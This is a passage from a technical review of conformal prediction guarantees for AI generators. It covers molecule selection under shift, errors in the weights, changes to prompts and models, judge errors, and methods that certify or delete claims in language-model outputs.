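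This guarantee also depends on how closely the old data resemble the new candidates. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) studied a common version that accounts for the share of inactive molecules in the archive. If 20% of the old molecules are inactive but 80% of the new ones are, the actual false discovery rate can approach 40% when the nominal rate is 10%. This is a realistic danger because archives often contain too many successes. In Srivastava and Kassetty's experiments, calibration on familiar scaffolds gave a false discovery rate of 30% against a target of 20%, while calibration on new scaffolds gave a rate consistent with the target.

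Comparing new molecules only with inactive old ones, as ConfHit does, removes the dependence on the archive's success rate, provided that predictions for inactive molecules have the same distribution among old and new molecules. Choi shows that a different problem then arises when hits are rare. With 99 inactive old molecules, no p-value can be below 1/100, so to select anything from 1,000 candidates at a 10% false discovery rate, the procedure has to select at least 100. If only 50 candidates are hits, at least half of any selection is false. The false share must average at most 10%, so a valid procedure can select something at most about a fifth of the time. With 999 inactive old molecules, the minimum selection falls to 10.

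### When the weights are wrong

ConfHit's guarantee is exact only if the density ratio is known. Laghuvarapu and colleagues estimate it from features that the activity model computes for each molecule, four numbers in the first task and eight in the second. They fit one smooth density to the old molecules and another to the generated ones, then take the ratio of the two.

This makes the covariate shift assumption stronger. Molecules with the same four numbers must be equally likely to be active, whether they are old or generated. The assumption can fail if a generator has learned to produce inactive structures that the model predicts to be active, even though structure determines activity in the same way for every molecule.

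Laghuvarapu and colleagues prove how far errors in the weights can raise the rate of false certificates. For a target t,

P( p-value ≤ t | no hit ) ≤ t + E[ ( t̂ × Δ⁺ + (1 − t̂) × Δ⁻ ) / W | no hit ].

Here W is the total true weight of the arrangements, and t̂ is the largest p-value they can give that doesn't exceed t. Δ⁺ is the excess weight the estimate gives low-scoring arrangements, and Δ⁻ is the weight it fails to give high-scoring ones. Both errors make the p-value too small, but if t̂ is 0.1, missing weight raises the bound nine times as much as the same amount of excess weight. The most dangerous mistake is therefore to underestimate how often the generator produces inactive molecules with high predictions.

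The team can't calculate this bound, because it depends on the unknown true weights. Errors in the estimated weights also compound, because the weight of an arrangement is a product. If the estimate is 20% too high for each of 15 molecules, relative to the rest of the pool, it is about 15 times too high for the batch (1.2^15 ≈ 15.4).

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) shows how unreliable such estimates can be. It tested coverage for five molecular properties on the 15% of molecules least like the rest. For penetration of the blood–brain barrier, actual coverage differed from the target by an average of 42 percentage points without weights and 33 points with weights from density estimates on eight features. For activity against HIV, weighting with 64 features widened the gap from about 19 points to 29. A new method with capped weights did better on most of the properties, particularly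 when it excluded the half of the new molecules least like the old ones. This was a harsher test than ConfHit's, because ConfHit's experiments discarded unfamiliar molecules first.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues suggest three diagnostics for the weights:

- **Balance:** After weighting, the average features of the old and generated molecules should agree. In the drug-likeness experiment, weighting reduced the distance between the averages from 0.062 to 0.011.
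- **An artificial shift:** The team splits its old molecules by scaffold and treats one part as new. Since it knows which of these are inactive, it can check that their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Weighting brought them much closer to this in both experiments.
- **Sensitivity:** The team changes the weights and sees whether its conclusions survive. Raising all the weights to various powers mostly changed the number of empty sets, while error stayed near or below the target.

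These checks can reveal bad weights, but passing them doesn't prove that the weights are good. Average features can match even when the rare, high-scoring molecules that matter most have the wrong weights. Raising the weights to a power never changes their order, so it doesn't show what happens if the estimate ranks molecules wrongly. All the published diagnostics also use HGraph2Graph, but the largest excess error occurred with Self-Edit.

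*Reliable algorithm selection for machine learning-guided design* (Fannjiang and Park, 2025) proposes a way to choose a molecular design algorithm whose products will meet a user's requirements. Its guarantee also assumes known density ratios.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated ratios can be noisy when the calibration set is small or the features suit the new molecules poorly. They tested only small molecules, without laboratory results, and expect proteins to need further work. If one program labels both the old and the generated molecules, a given structure gets the same label in both sets, so the tests can't measure how ConfHit would perform if old and new measurements of the same structure differed.

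## Does the guarantee survive new prompts, an updated generator or an unreliable judge?

A threshold is calibrated for one stream of prompts, one version of a generator and one way of judging candidates. If the prompts or the generator change, new cases stop being exchangeable with the calibration cases. If the judge makes mistakes, the guarantee covers something other than what the user wants. In either case, the method keeps returning sets as before, so the user sees no sign of a problem.

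### When the mix of prompts changes

Suppose a team calibrates a coding assistant at α = 0.1 on a stream in which 80% of prompts concern websites and 20% concern numerical computing. The sets contain a working program for 96% of the website prompts and 66% of the numerical ones, so overall coverage is 90%. If numerical prompts later make up half of the stream, coverage falls to 81%, and if they make up 80%, it falls to 72%, even though the assistant performs as well as before on both kinds of task.

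A team that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart can calibrate a separate threshold for each, and the guarantee then no longer depends on the mix. This requires enough judged prompts of each kind, and it doesn't help with a topic that is missing from the calibration set.

A new topic may also have a higher sampling-failure floor. Going by Azizi's match rates, a user who calibrated Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and then switched to SimpleQA could get at most 35.6% coverage from the model's answers at any threshold.

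A team often has prompts from the new topic but no judged answers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapt density-ratio weighting to this case. They represent each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers and estimate the weights from these lists.

Ordinary weighting can easily make the threshold infinite here, and the method then returns every possible answer. The threshold calculation treats the new prompt as a case with an infinite score, so the threshold is infinite whenever the new prompt has more than a fraction α of the total weight. For example, if 500 old prompts have a total weight of 500 and the new prompt has a weight of 100, the new prompt has 17% of the total, which is too much for α = 0.1. Lin and colleagues replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight among the old prompts. If that is 5, the new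 prompt has only 1% of the total and the threshold stays finite.

On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, this gave more reliable coverage than unweighted calibration, especially under large shifts. But a huge weight on a new prompt is a sign that the old prompts provide little information about it, and the cap removes that warning. Weighting also can't correct for differences that the numbers don't capture. For example, two requests for a sorting function may look almost identical even if one is for a programming language that the generator hardly knows.

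### Tests across subjects

Another approach is to look for scores that remain informative when the subject changes. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues tested a score based on a language model's internal computations. For each sampled answer, they measured how much including the question in the model's input raised the probability of the answer's words at each layer of the network, then added up the results. The final score gives equal weight to this total and to how often the model repeats the answer. They reasoned that the middle layers may keep distinctions between good and bad answers that the final output loses.

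They calibrated on one subject from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and tested on another. Averaged over five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the miss rate fell from 14.4% with an earlier method, SConU-Pro, to 11.9%, and the average set shrank from 2.17 answers to 1.80. Both measures improved for all five models.

It is less clear that the score is particularly robust to a change of subject, because it helped nearly as much on TriviaQA, where calibration and test questions came from the same pool. There, the miss rate fell by 2.2 to 2.3 percentage points and the sets shrank by about 14%. The cross-subject averages also come without a target error level, so they show fewer misses than the earlier method but not that coverage reached a promised level. Wang and colleagues claim only that the score ranks answers better, and say it doesn't restore validity under a shift. Computing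 the score also requires the model's internals, which companies that sell access to their models don't usually provide.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in methods that delete doubtful claims from a model's answer. With Llama-3.2-3B as the scoring model, the guarantee frequently failed on all three datasets when the calibration data came from a different distribution than the test data. Scores based on logical entailment had seemed robust with Qwen3-4B but did worse with Llama, so robustness has to be tested again whenever the scoring model changes.

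### Conversations and hostile prompts

Quach and colleagues assume independent prompts, which rules out conversations in which each turn depends on the last. Related turns provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. In the earlier example, 30 misses among 200 independent prompts were just few enough to certify a miss rate of at most 20%, with a p-value of 0.043. Suppose instead that the 200 prompts come from 20 conversations of ten turns each, and that all the turns in a conversation succeed or fail together. The 30 misses then amount to three failed conversations out of 20, and the p-value rises to 0.41.

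Later turns also differ from first turns because they contain the generator's own earlier answers. If the assistant misinterprets a request at the start, the error may affect its answers for the rest of the conversation. The team can avoid both problems by treating each whole conversation as one case, but then it needs many judged conversations.

A shift can also make a method too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026) calibrated upper limits on the cost of AI requests using short conversations, then applied them to long ones. With a 90% target, the fixed threshold covered 98.8% of cases, so the system needlessly rejected work. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, brought coverage back to 90.0%. It adjusts the error level after every case:

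new level = old level + γ × (α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the set missed and 0 if it didn't. With γ = 0.02, the value in that test, and α = 0.1, each miss lowers the level by 0.018 and each success raises it by 0.002. The level therefore holds steady only if about one case in ten is a miss.

For generated programs, this would require someone to check every set after use. The method also controls only the long-run average coverage, so coverage can be poor for a while after a sudden change. If the generator's floor is above 10%, the level keeps falling until the method abstains or returns every candidate it has.

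Prompts from someone who wants the method to fail are harder to deal with. A 90% guarantee allows misses on 10% of prompts, and someone who can find those prompts may send only those. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that misleading context cut coverage on unchanged multiple-choice questions from 90% to between 74% and 76%. Recalibrating on such context restored coverage, but only by enlarging the average set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Reweighting old cases doesn't work against an opponent who can change tactics, because there is no fixed distribution of new cases to weight them towards.

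### What a stress test can add

A team can measure in advance how foreseeable changes, such as rephrased prompts, affect its method. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) provide a certificate for a related problem in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Their "candidate generator" is a filter, such as a search that selects documents for lawyers to review, and the danger is that it leaves out relevant documents.

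The user first specifies a procedure for making variants of a document, such as paraphrasing it or adding scanning errors, and then applies it to a random sample of relevant documents. A document fails if the filter rejects at least one of its variants. Each document counts once, however many variants it has, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution and gives an exact upper limit on the true failure rate. If none of 59 documents fails, the rate is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. Lowering the limit to 1% requires 299 documents without a failure.

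The same calculation works for a coding assistant. Suppose a team takes 300 fresh prompts, writes five paraphrases of each, and runs its calibrated method on all the paraphrases. If 30 prompts have at least one paraphrase whose set misses, the true share of such prompts is at most about 13%, with 95% confidence. Requiring every paraphrase to succeed is a demanding standard. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of a miss, 41% of prompts would have at least one. To bound the average miss rate instead, the team can pick one paraphrase of each prompt at random and count the misses among those.

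The certificate covers only variants made by the declared procedure, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress that it doesn't establish robustness in general. Testing paraphrases doesn't show whether coverage holds for new topics or against an opponent who uses other methods. The test also measures a loss of coverage but doesn't repair it.

Another of their results doesn't carry over to generative models. They prove that a user who wants to limit what a filter has missed must check some of the documents it rejected. A generator has no such pool to sample, because nobody has a list of the programs it could have written but didn't.

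### When the generator changes

A threshold applies to the scale of a particular model's scores, and even a small change in settings can alter that scale. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Suppose the bug classifier from the first section gives three modules probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, and the team returns every module with at least 17%. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives 81%, 14% and 5%. The order is the same, but the second module is now below the threshold, so the set misses the faulty module if it was that one.

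*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* measured this effect with eight small models. The tests covered twelve settings, combining four temperatures with three levels of numerical precision, which companies often lower to save memory. The table compares coverage by where the threshold came from, at the lowest temperature and lowest precision, with a 90% target.

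| Benchmark | Calibrated at the same setting | Average over the other 11 settings | Worst of the other settings | All 12 settings pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 68.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 81.8% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 86.7% |

The questions and trained models were the same throughout. Coverage was most sensitive at low temperatures, but how much it fell was hard to predict. On DBpedia-14, a text classification task, average coverage with mismatched settings ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another.

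A user who doesn't know which setting will be used can calibrate at each one and take the highest threshold. This guarantees coverage at every setting, and it restored coverage in nearly all of the tests, but it made the sets larger.

In these tests, the possible answers were the same at every setting and only their scores changed. When a generator writes its own candidates, a new version or setting also changes the candidates. The team in an earlier example calibrated a limit of 14 draws per prompt. On a prompt where each draw succeeds 15% of the time, all 14 fail about 10% of the time. If an update lowers the success rate to 10%, all 14 fail 23% of the time. Even an update that improves single answers can lower the chance of success over many draws, as some kinds of reinforcement learning do.

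Accuracy checks may not reveal a loss of coverage. *Continual Calibration* (2026) reports that coverage can collapse before accuracy does when developers fine-tune a model on one task after another. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, while coverage also depends on the probabilities of the other answers. The paper proposes keeping a small set of judged cases for each task and recalculating the thresholds after every update, without changing the training. Its formal results cover classification tasks, and its work on free text is only exploratory.

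### What recalibration and monitoring cost

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of how to protect exercises against cheating with AI, requires repeating its calibration after any change to the model version, prompt, decoding settings, tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model) or system configuration. That calibration isn't conformal, but the same rule makes sense for coverage guarantees, since any of these changes can alter the candidates or their scores.

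Recalibrating after a generator update takes only computing time if a program can apply the acceptance rule. If people have to check the candidates, their old verdicts are of little use because the updated generator produces new candidates. In the X-ray experiments of Kladny and colleagues, SCOPE-Gen needed about 4.2 verdicts for each of 600 calibration prompts, so a radiologist would have to read about 2,500 reports after every update.

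*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes a check that takes much less work. The user asks each of 50 to 100 questions several times, and a person marks the most common answer to each question as right or wrong. The user then divides the number of right answers by the number of questions plus one. With 46 right answers out of 50, the result is 46/51, or 90.2%.

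On average, this figure is slightly below the true accuracy of the most common answer. But with 50 checks it varies by about four percentage points from one sample to the next, so a single result may well be too high. It also describes one answer rather than a set. To calibrate a set, the person would have to keep checking down the list until they found an acceptable answer whenever the most common one was wrong.

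A team can also check coverage at regular intervals and recalibrate only when coverage seems to have fallen. Suppose it judges the sets for 100 random prompts every month and raises an alarm at 16 or more misses. If coverage is still 90%, a false alarm occurs in about 4% of months. The chance of at least one false alarm over a year is then 39%, so the team should confirm an alarm on fresh prompts. If coverage has dropped to 80%, the check detects this about 87% of the time. A smaller drop, to 87% coverage, would usually go unnoticed for months.

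Companies that sell access to a model can also change it without telling users. A team that isn't told of a change can't recalibrate when it happens, so regular checks are its main protection.

### When the judge is stricter than the user

Coverage guarantees apply to candidates that the acceptance rule accepts, which may not be the ones a user would accept. Quach and colleagues showed that a guarantee still holds for the true standard if the rule is stricter than that standard. Let A(y) be the true verdict on candidate y and Ā(y) the stricter rule's verdict, where 1 means accepted, and suppose that Ā(y) ≤ A(y) for every candidate. Any set with a candidate that passes the stricter rule then also has one that meets the true standard, so the true miss rate can't be higher than the miss rate under the stricter rule. An upper limit on the miss rate under the stricter rule therefore also applies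 to the true miss rate.

Exact matching, a typical stricter rule, rejects "the United Kingdom" if the reference answer is "Britain", but it rarely accepts a wrong answer. It raises the sampling-failure floor and makes sets larger because it counts some good candidates as failures.

The proof requires that the judge never accept a bad candidate. It therefore doesn't cover a judge that wrongly rejects 20% of good candidates and wrongly accepts 1% of bad ones, even though that judge is strict on the whole.

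### When the judge accepts too much

Even a small rate of false acceptance can do a lot of damage, because a set counts as a success if the judge accepts any one of its candidates. Suppose every set has ten programs, and the judge wrongly accepts each bad program with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. A set of ten bad programs then passes with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Suppose also that the judge never rejects a good program. If c is the true coverage, then

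judged coverage = c + (1 − c) × 0.40.

A judged coverage of 90% therefore means a true coverage of only about 83%. More generally, with k candidates and a false-accept rate of f, the true miss rate is the judged miss rate divided by (1 − f)^k. The table shows true coverage when judged coverage is 90%.

| False-accept rate | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 87.8% |
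| 5% | 89.5% | 83.3% | 72.1% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 71.3% | 17.7% |

The loss is smaller if the judge's errors are correlated. If it accepts either all ten bad programs or none of them, the true coverage at a 5% rate is 89.5%, the same as for one candidate. Wrong rejections lower judged coverage. Suppose each successful set has just one good program and the judge rejects it 10% of the time. If the judge also accepts each bad program independently 5% of the time, judged coverage of 90% means true coverage of about 93%. A user who knows only the judge's overall accuracy can't tell whether judged coverage is too high or too low.

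A lenient judge also makes the sampling-failure floor look lower than it is. If an assistant can never solve 20% of prompts, a judge with a 5% false-accept rate will accept at least one of 25 programs on 72% of those prompts, so the floor will appear to be 5.5%. The team would conclude that it can reach a 10% error level, but any method that returns a set for every prompt must miss on at least 20% of prompts.

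### Language models as judges

Researchers often use language models to decide which answers are correct. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), for example, GPT-4o judged answers to trivia and mathematics questions. Two such judges can disagree a great deal, as they did over the apparent failures in Azizi's experiments.

Mouzouni splits a judge's error into random variation and bias, which is the gap between its average verdict and the truth. Asking the same judge repeatedly averages out the random variation but leaves the bias. For example, a judge that tends to favour long answers will favour them just as much however many times it is asked.

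Errors in calibration labels can make a method more cautious instead of too lenient. *SCOPE* (2026), which is unrelated to SCOPE-Gen, calibrates language models that choose the better of two responses and lets them abstain when unsure. One set of tests randomly reversed between 5% and 20% of the calibration labels. The method abstained more often and didn't silently exceed its error limit. At 20%, it abstained on nearly everything in many of the tests.

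Here the noise makes a good judge look worse than it is. If 5% of its choices are wrong and 10% of the labels are reversed, it appears wrong 14% of the time. The same kind of noise can make a set of ten bad programs look better than it is, because reversing even one verdict turns a miss into an apparent success.

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) correct for a judge's errors when testing a language model. They use a small sample labelled by people to estimate how often the judge accepts good outputs and how often it accepts bad ones. They then adjust the pass mark for a much larger sample labelled only by the judge, adding a margin to allow for error in these estimates. They prove that the chance of wrongly certifying a model stays within the chosen limit, even with small samples.

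For candidate sets, the natural version is to have people check whole sets, since the judge's errors within a set may be related. If the judge passes a share r of the good sets and a share s of the bad ones, then

true coverage = (judged coverage − s) / (r − s).

With r = 1, s = 0.40 and a judged coverage of 90%, this gives 83%, as before. But if the estimate of s comes from only 50 bad sets, of which the judge passed 20, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 55%, and the true coverage could be anywhere from 78% to 86%. At 83% coverage, people would have to check about 300 sets to find 50 bad ones. Both rates must also stay the same in use, so the team has to estimate them again if an updated generator makes mistakes that the judge misses more often.

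## What does a guarantee that holds still leave unprotected?

Suppose new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts, the generator stays the same, and the judge makes no mistakes. The coding assistant's sets then contain a working program for 90% of prompts, as promised. But the assistant may still fail on about half of the hard prompts, the programmer doesn't know which program in a set works, and nothing limits what the other programs do.

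### Hard prompts

Coverage can average 90% when it is 99% on the easiest four-fifths of prompts and 54% on the rest (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.90). A single threshold tends to produce this pattern because the best working program's score is usually well inside the threshold on easy prompts but often outside it on hard ones.

Coverage can fall short for the sets that look most certain. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) calibrated sets of multiple-choice answers for 90% coverage. When a Qwen model's set had only one option, that option was right for 84–87% of English questions and 71–78% of Arabic ones. Sets that listed every option always contained the right answer, which raised the average.

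*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) makes the threshold depend on the prompt. Its method, Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), uses a verifier, a separate model that gives better candidates lower scores.

1. For each calibration prompt, record the lowest score of any correct candidate. A set covers the prompt exactly when its threshold is at or above this "success score".
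2. Describe each prompt by a few features. One choice is a difficulty measure T, the average verifier score of the prompt's candidates, together with its square.
3. Fit a curve a + bT + cT² that lies above about 90% of the success scores. The fitting method, quantile regression, penalises a score above the curve nine times as heavily as one equally far below it.
4. The new prompt's success score is unknown, so add it to the data with a guessed value s and refit the curve. The threshold is the largest s that is still on or below the refitted curve.

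The result is a guarantee for weighted averages. For any weighting f(X) that is never negative and that the features can express,

E[ f(X) × covered ] ≥ (1 − α) × E[ f(X) ],

where "covered" is 1 if the set contains a correct candidate and 0 otherwise. The proof starts from the fact that moving the best-fitting curve slightly in the direction of f can't reduce the total penalty. This implies that the success scores on or below the curve carry at least a share 1 − α of the total f-weight, and exchangeability extends the result to the new prompt.

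If the features record only whether a prompt concerns websites or numerical computing, the formula guarantees 90% coverage for each topic. If the features are T and T², it guarantees 90% average coverage when prompts are weighted by a quadratic in T, such as T². It doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for the hardest fifth of prompts, because no quadratic equals 1 on that fifth and 0 elsewhere.

The proof also requires at least one correct candidate among the samples. In their simulations, Ye and colleagues assign the worst success score, 1, to a prompt with no correct candidate. The prompt then wrongly counts as covered when the threshold is 1, as in the proof with infinite thresholds discussed earlier. This matters most for hard prompts. If the assistant never solves 30% of the prompts in the hardest fifth, the sampling-failure floor is only 6% overall, but no threshold can give 90% coverage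 within that fifth.

A variant called CFC-PAC uses a stricter error level to protect against an unlucky calibration set. Its "conditional" certificate is conditional on the calibration set but averages over all prompts, so it gives no added protection for hard prompts specifically. It also assumes that each prompt's success score has a smooth distribution, which rules out a generator that sometimes produces no correct candidate. The simulations used δ = 0.90, at which the theorem guarantees the target coverage for only 10% of calibration sets.

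In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for a single threshold and the second is for CFC-PAC. Prompts are grouped by difficulty, and the worst group is the one with the lowest coverage.

| Test | Target | Overall coverage | Worst group | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 90% | 90.2% / 90.8% | 57.4% / 89.1% | 16.7 / 15.9 |
| GSM8K | 95% | 95.1% / 95.2% | 79.9% / 88.8% | 4.7 / 4.6 |
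| TriviaQA | 80% | 80.0% / 80.1% | 65.1% / 76.3% | 1.4 / 1.7 |

Coverage of the worst group rose in all three tests, but on the two real datasets, nearly all of the gain came from fitting a curve. The same kind of curve without the conformal correction reached 88.5% and 76.3%. On GSM8K, returning only the top-ranked answer covered 96.4% of problems and 86.5% of the worst group. A shortened version of CFC, which drops some of the accepted candidates, gave smaller sets but covered only 76.2% on TriviaQA, because the theorem's guarantee is for the full set of accepted candidates. Ye and colleagues also prove that prompt-dependent thresholds can make sets smaller under certain conditions. In their simulations, this happened at the 90% target but not at looser ones.

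### Why no method can protect every single prompt

A 90% guarantee for each individual prompt would close the gap. But Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, cite earlier proofs that a method with such a guarantee must return vacuous sets unless it makes further assumptions.

A calibration set provides no information about kinds of prompt too rare to appear in it. Suppose one prompt in a million concerns an obscure programming language in which the assistant never writes a working program. The chance that 1,000 calibration prompts include this language is about 0.1%, so calibration almost always gives the same result as if the assistant were fluent in it. To meet a 90% guarantee for such a prompt, the method would have to abstain on it at least 90% of the time. Any new prompt could belong to a similarly rare kind, so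 the method would have to abstain on about 90% of all prompts.

The argument doesn't apply to a prompt that recurs often enough to have its own calibration cases, or to groups large enough to appear in the calibration set. Guarantees for such groups are therefore possible, but someone has to choose the groups, and a weakness that affects only some prompts in each group stays hidden.

### Finding the candidate that works

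Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) object in *Conformal Alignment* that a guarantee for a set may not be practical, because users must still work out which output is acceptable. At 90% coverage, if each successful set of five programs contains only one that works, a programmer who picks from a set at random gets a working program 18% of the time.

The objection matters little when checking is quick. A programmer with a test suite can run five programs in seconds and keep one that passes. The guarantee then helps mainly with planning how many programs to generate. Experts can also choose among candidates, but this is only worthwhile if checking them takes less time than doing the work themselves. A radiologist who has to compare seven draft reports with an X-ray might prefer to write the report. A patient who receives seven answers to a medical question usually can't check any of them.

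Gui and colleagues therefore certify single outputs. The generator writes one report for each X-ray, and a second model, trained on judged examples, predicts how good each report is. Every new report gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of unacceptable calibration reports predicted to be at least as good) / (n + 1).

With 499 calibration reports, a new report that ranks below two unacceptable ones has a p-value of 3/500, or 0.006. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, described earlier for molecules, then determines how many reports to select. With 100 new reports and a limit of 10%, it can select six reports if their p-values are all 0.006 or less. On average, at most 10% of the selected reports are unacceptable.

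The other patients get no automatic report, so human experts have to handle their cases. The number of reports selected depends on how well the second model separates good reports from bad ones and on how many good ones the generator writes. The 10% is an average over batches, so a particular batch may be worse.

A system that answers one question at a time can use a fixed cutoff instead. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a rule that releases an output only if its score meets the cutoff. For most calibration sets, this keeps the average error among released outputs below the chosen limit.

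### Deleting doubtful claims

A long answer may be mostly right, so rejecting all of it is wasteful. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split an answer into separate claims, score each one, and delete those below a threshold. To set the threshold, they record the highest score of any false claim in each calibration answer. For example, if the true claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and the only false one scores 0.6, they record 0.6. They use the usual ranked value of these records as the threshold. After these deletions, a new answer contains no false claims with probability at least 1 − α.

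A test on GPT-4 used 50 prompts from each of three collections, with every claim checked by hand. About 25% of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims, and deleting about half of the claims raised this to about 80%. On Natural Questions, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested claim deletion on systems that search for evidence before answering, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. At a 95% target, only 17–60% of answers had any text left, depending on the model and the questions. Evidence supported every remaining claim in 89–96% of the answers that still had text.

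In the worst case, GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, 65% of answers were fully supported without deletion, but with deletion about 15% of questions got an answer that was both non-empty and fully supported. The small calibration sets explain part of this loss. Each claim's score depends on how closely it matches the retrieved passages. With 30 cases and a 95% target, the threshold is the highest score of any unsupported claim in the calibration answers, so one unsupported claim that closely resembles a retrieved passage can leave most later answers empty.

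*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that only 78% and 72% of non-empty answers were fully supported in two of its comparisons. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* notes that a filter can also score well by leaving only generic statements that don't answer the question.

Cherian and colleagues let the error level vary by prompt, which preserves more of the text but weakens the guarantee. When they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee of no false claims required deleting nearly the whole answer, but a 63% guarantee preserved almost all of it. When they aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims in each medical answer, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. Among similar prompts, answers with a stated probability of 70–80% should be free of false claims 70–80% of the time,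 and in their tests the stated probabilities were close to the real ones.

Deleting doubtful claims works better for biographies than for reasoning, where each step depends on earlier ones. In one mathematics problem, Mohri and Hashimoto's method removed a wrong step and left the user to finish the calculation. Coherent factuality, which Maxon Rubin-Toles and four co-authors introduced in 2025, keeps a step only if the steps that support it are also kept. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this requires knowing the true logical dependencies between steps, which may be unavailable. Deletion rarely works for programs, because removing the doubtful lines usually breaks the rest.

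### Sampling from a corrected distribution

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, keep answers whole and change which ones the user is likely to receive. They score each answer by multiplying the confidence scores of all its claims, then sample only from answers that score at least τ. They also include abstention as an option with a small weight, 0.1 in their experiments.

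Suppose the generator writes 20 answers and five pass the threshold. Those five have a combined weight of 0.9 × 5/20 = 0.225, so the user gets one of them with probability 0.225/0.325, or 69%, and an abstention otherwise. If no answer passes, the method always abstains. If all 20 pass, it still abstains 10% of the time.

Calibration selects the lowest τ that keeps the average error within α. For a single prompt, raising τ can increase the error, since it may remove a right answer and leave a wrong one. The method therefore replaces the error at each τ with the largest error at that τ or any higher one, so that the usual proof applies. The guarantee is exact when the user receives one of a fixed number of draws, as in the example. For a sampler that draws directly from the corrected distribution, the guarantee holds only in the limit of many calibration draws per prompt.

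Emmenegger and colleagues compared corrected sampling with claim deletion, using Llama-3.3-70B. On competition mathematics, deletion left many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. When corrected sampling did not abstain, its answers became more complete as the target rose. On biographies, deletion did better overall because a language model judge rated heavily edited answers above refusals. The biographies that corrected sampling returned were also slightly less likely to be entirely correct than those left after deletion.

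This method gives no answer to prompts for which the generator produces nothing reliable. It also needs many judgments. Each calibration for mathematics used 9,000 judged solutions, 20 for each of 450 problems, although a language model did the judging.

### Choosing the error level afterwards

All the methods above require the user to fix the error level, or a rule for setting it, before seeing the scores. A programmer who chose α = 0.1 may notice afterward that the same candidates would have passed at 0.01, but claiming the stricter level then invalidates the guarantee.

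Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2026), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, allow this kind of choice. Let f be any non-negative rating that is meant to be high for correct responses, and let F be the sum, over the n calibration prompts, of the highest rating that any incorrect response received. A new response's e-score is

e-score = (f + F) / ((n + 1) × f).

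With 99 calibration prompts and F = 4, a response with a rating of 1 has an e-score of 5/100, or 0.05. A rating of 0.5 gives 4.5/50, or 0.09. The user looks at the scores, picks any α, and keeps the responses with e-scores of at most α. The guarantee is

E[ error / α ] ≤ 1,

where error is 1 if the user keeps any incorrect response and 0 otherwise. An error therefore counts as 100 if the user chose α = 0.01 but only 10 if the user chose 0.1.

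This holds because the ratio is largest when α equals the lowest e-score of any incorrect response to the new prompt. The ratio is then n + 1 times the new prompt's share of a total, to which each of the n + 1 prompts contributes the highest rating among its incorrect responses. By exchangeability, the new prompt's expected share is at most 1/(n + 1), so the expected ratio is at most 1.

On mathematical solutions in which human experts had marked the first wrong step, e-scores kept the average ratio within the limit. With ordinary conformal p-values, the ratio exceeded the limit unless they excluded every response. E-scores let the user choose α freely, but they keep fewer correct responses at the same level. Their guarantee is also harder to interpret, because it limits an average ratio rather than the error rate at the level the user chose.

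### The rest of the set

Coverage requires only one acceptable candidate, however bad the others are. Suppose that each program has an independent 2% chance of being harmful, for example by deleting the user's files. A set of 20 contains at least one harmful program with probability 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. With 69 programs, the number that the generator with mixed prompts needed for 90% coverage, the probability rises to 75%. A weak generator needs larger sets to reach the same coverage, so it exposes the user to more harmful candidates.

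The probability is lower if harmful programs cluster on a few prompts, and only 2% if the programs for each prompt are either all harmful or all harmless. Adding harmlessness to the acceptance rule doesn't help, because the guarantee would still concern only one candidate.

Several of the methods could limit harm if the user calibrated them for it:

- **A harm filter:** The loss is 1 if any harmful candidate remains in the set. A stricter filter can only remove candidates, so the loss never rises and conformal risk control applies. Cherian and colleagues extend claim deletion to any loss of this kind, including toxic content, with guarantees for chosen groups of prompts.
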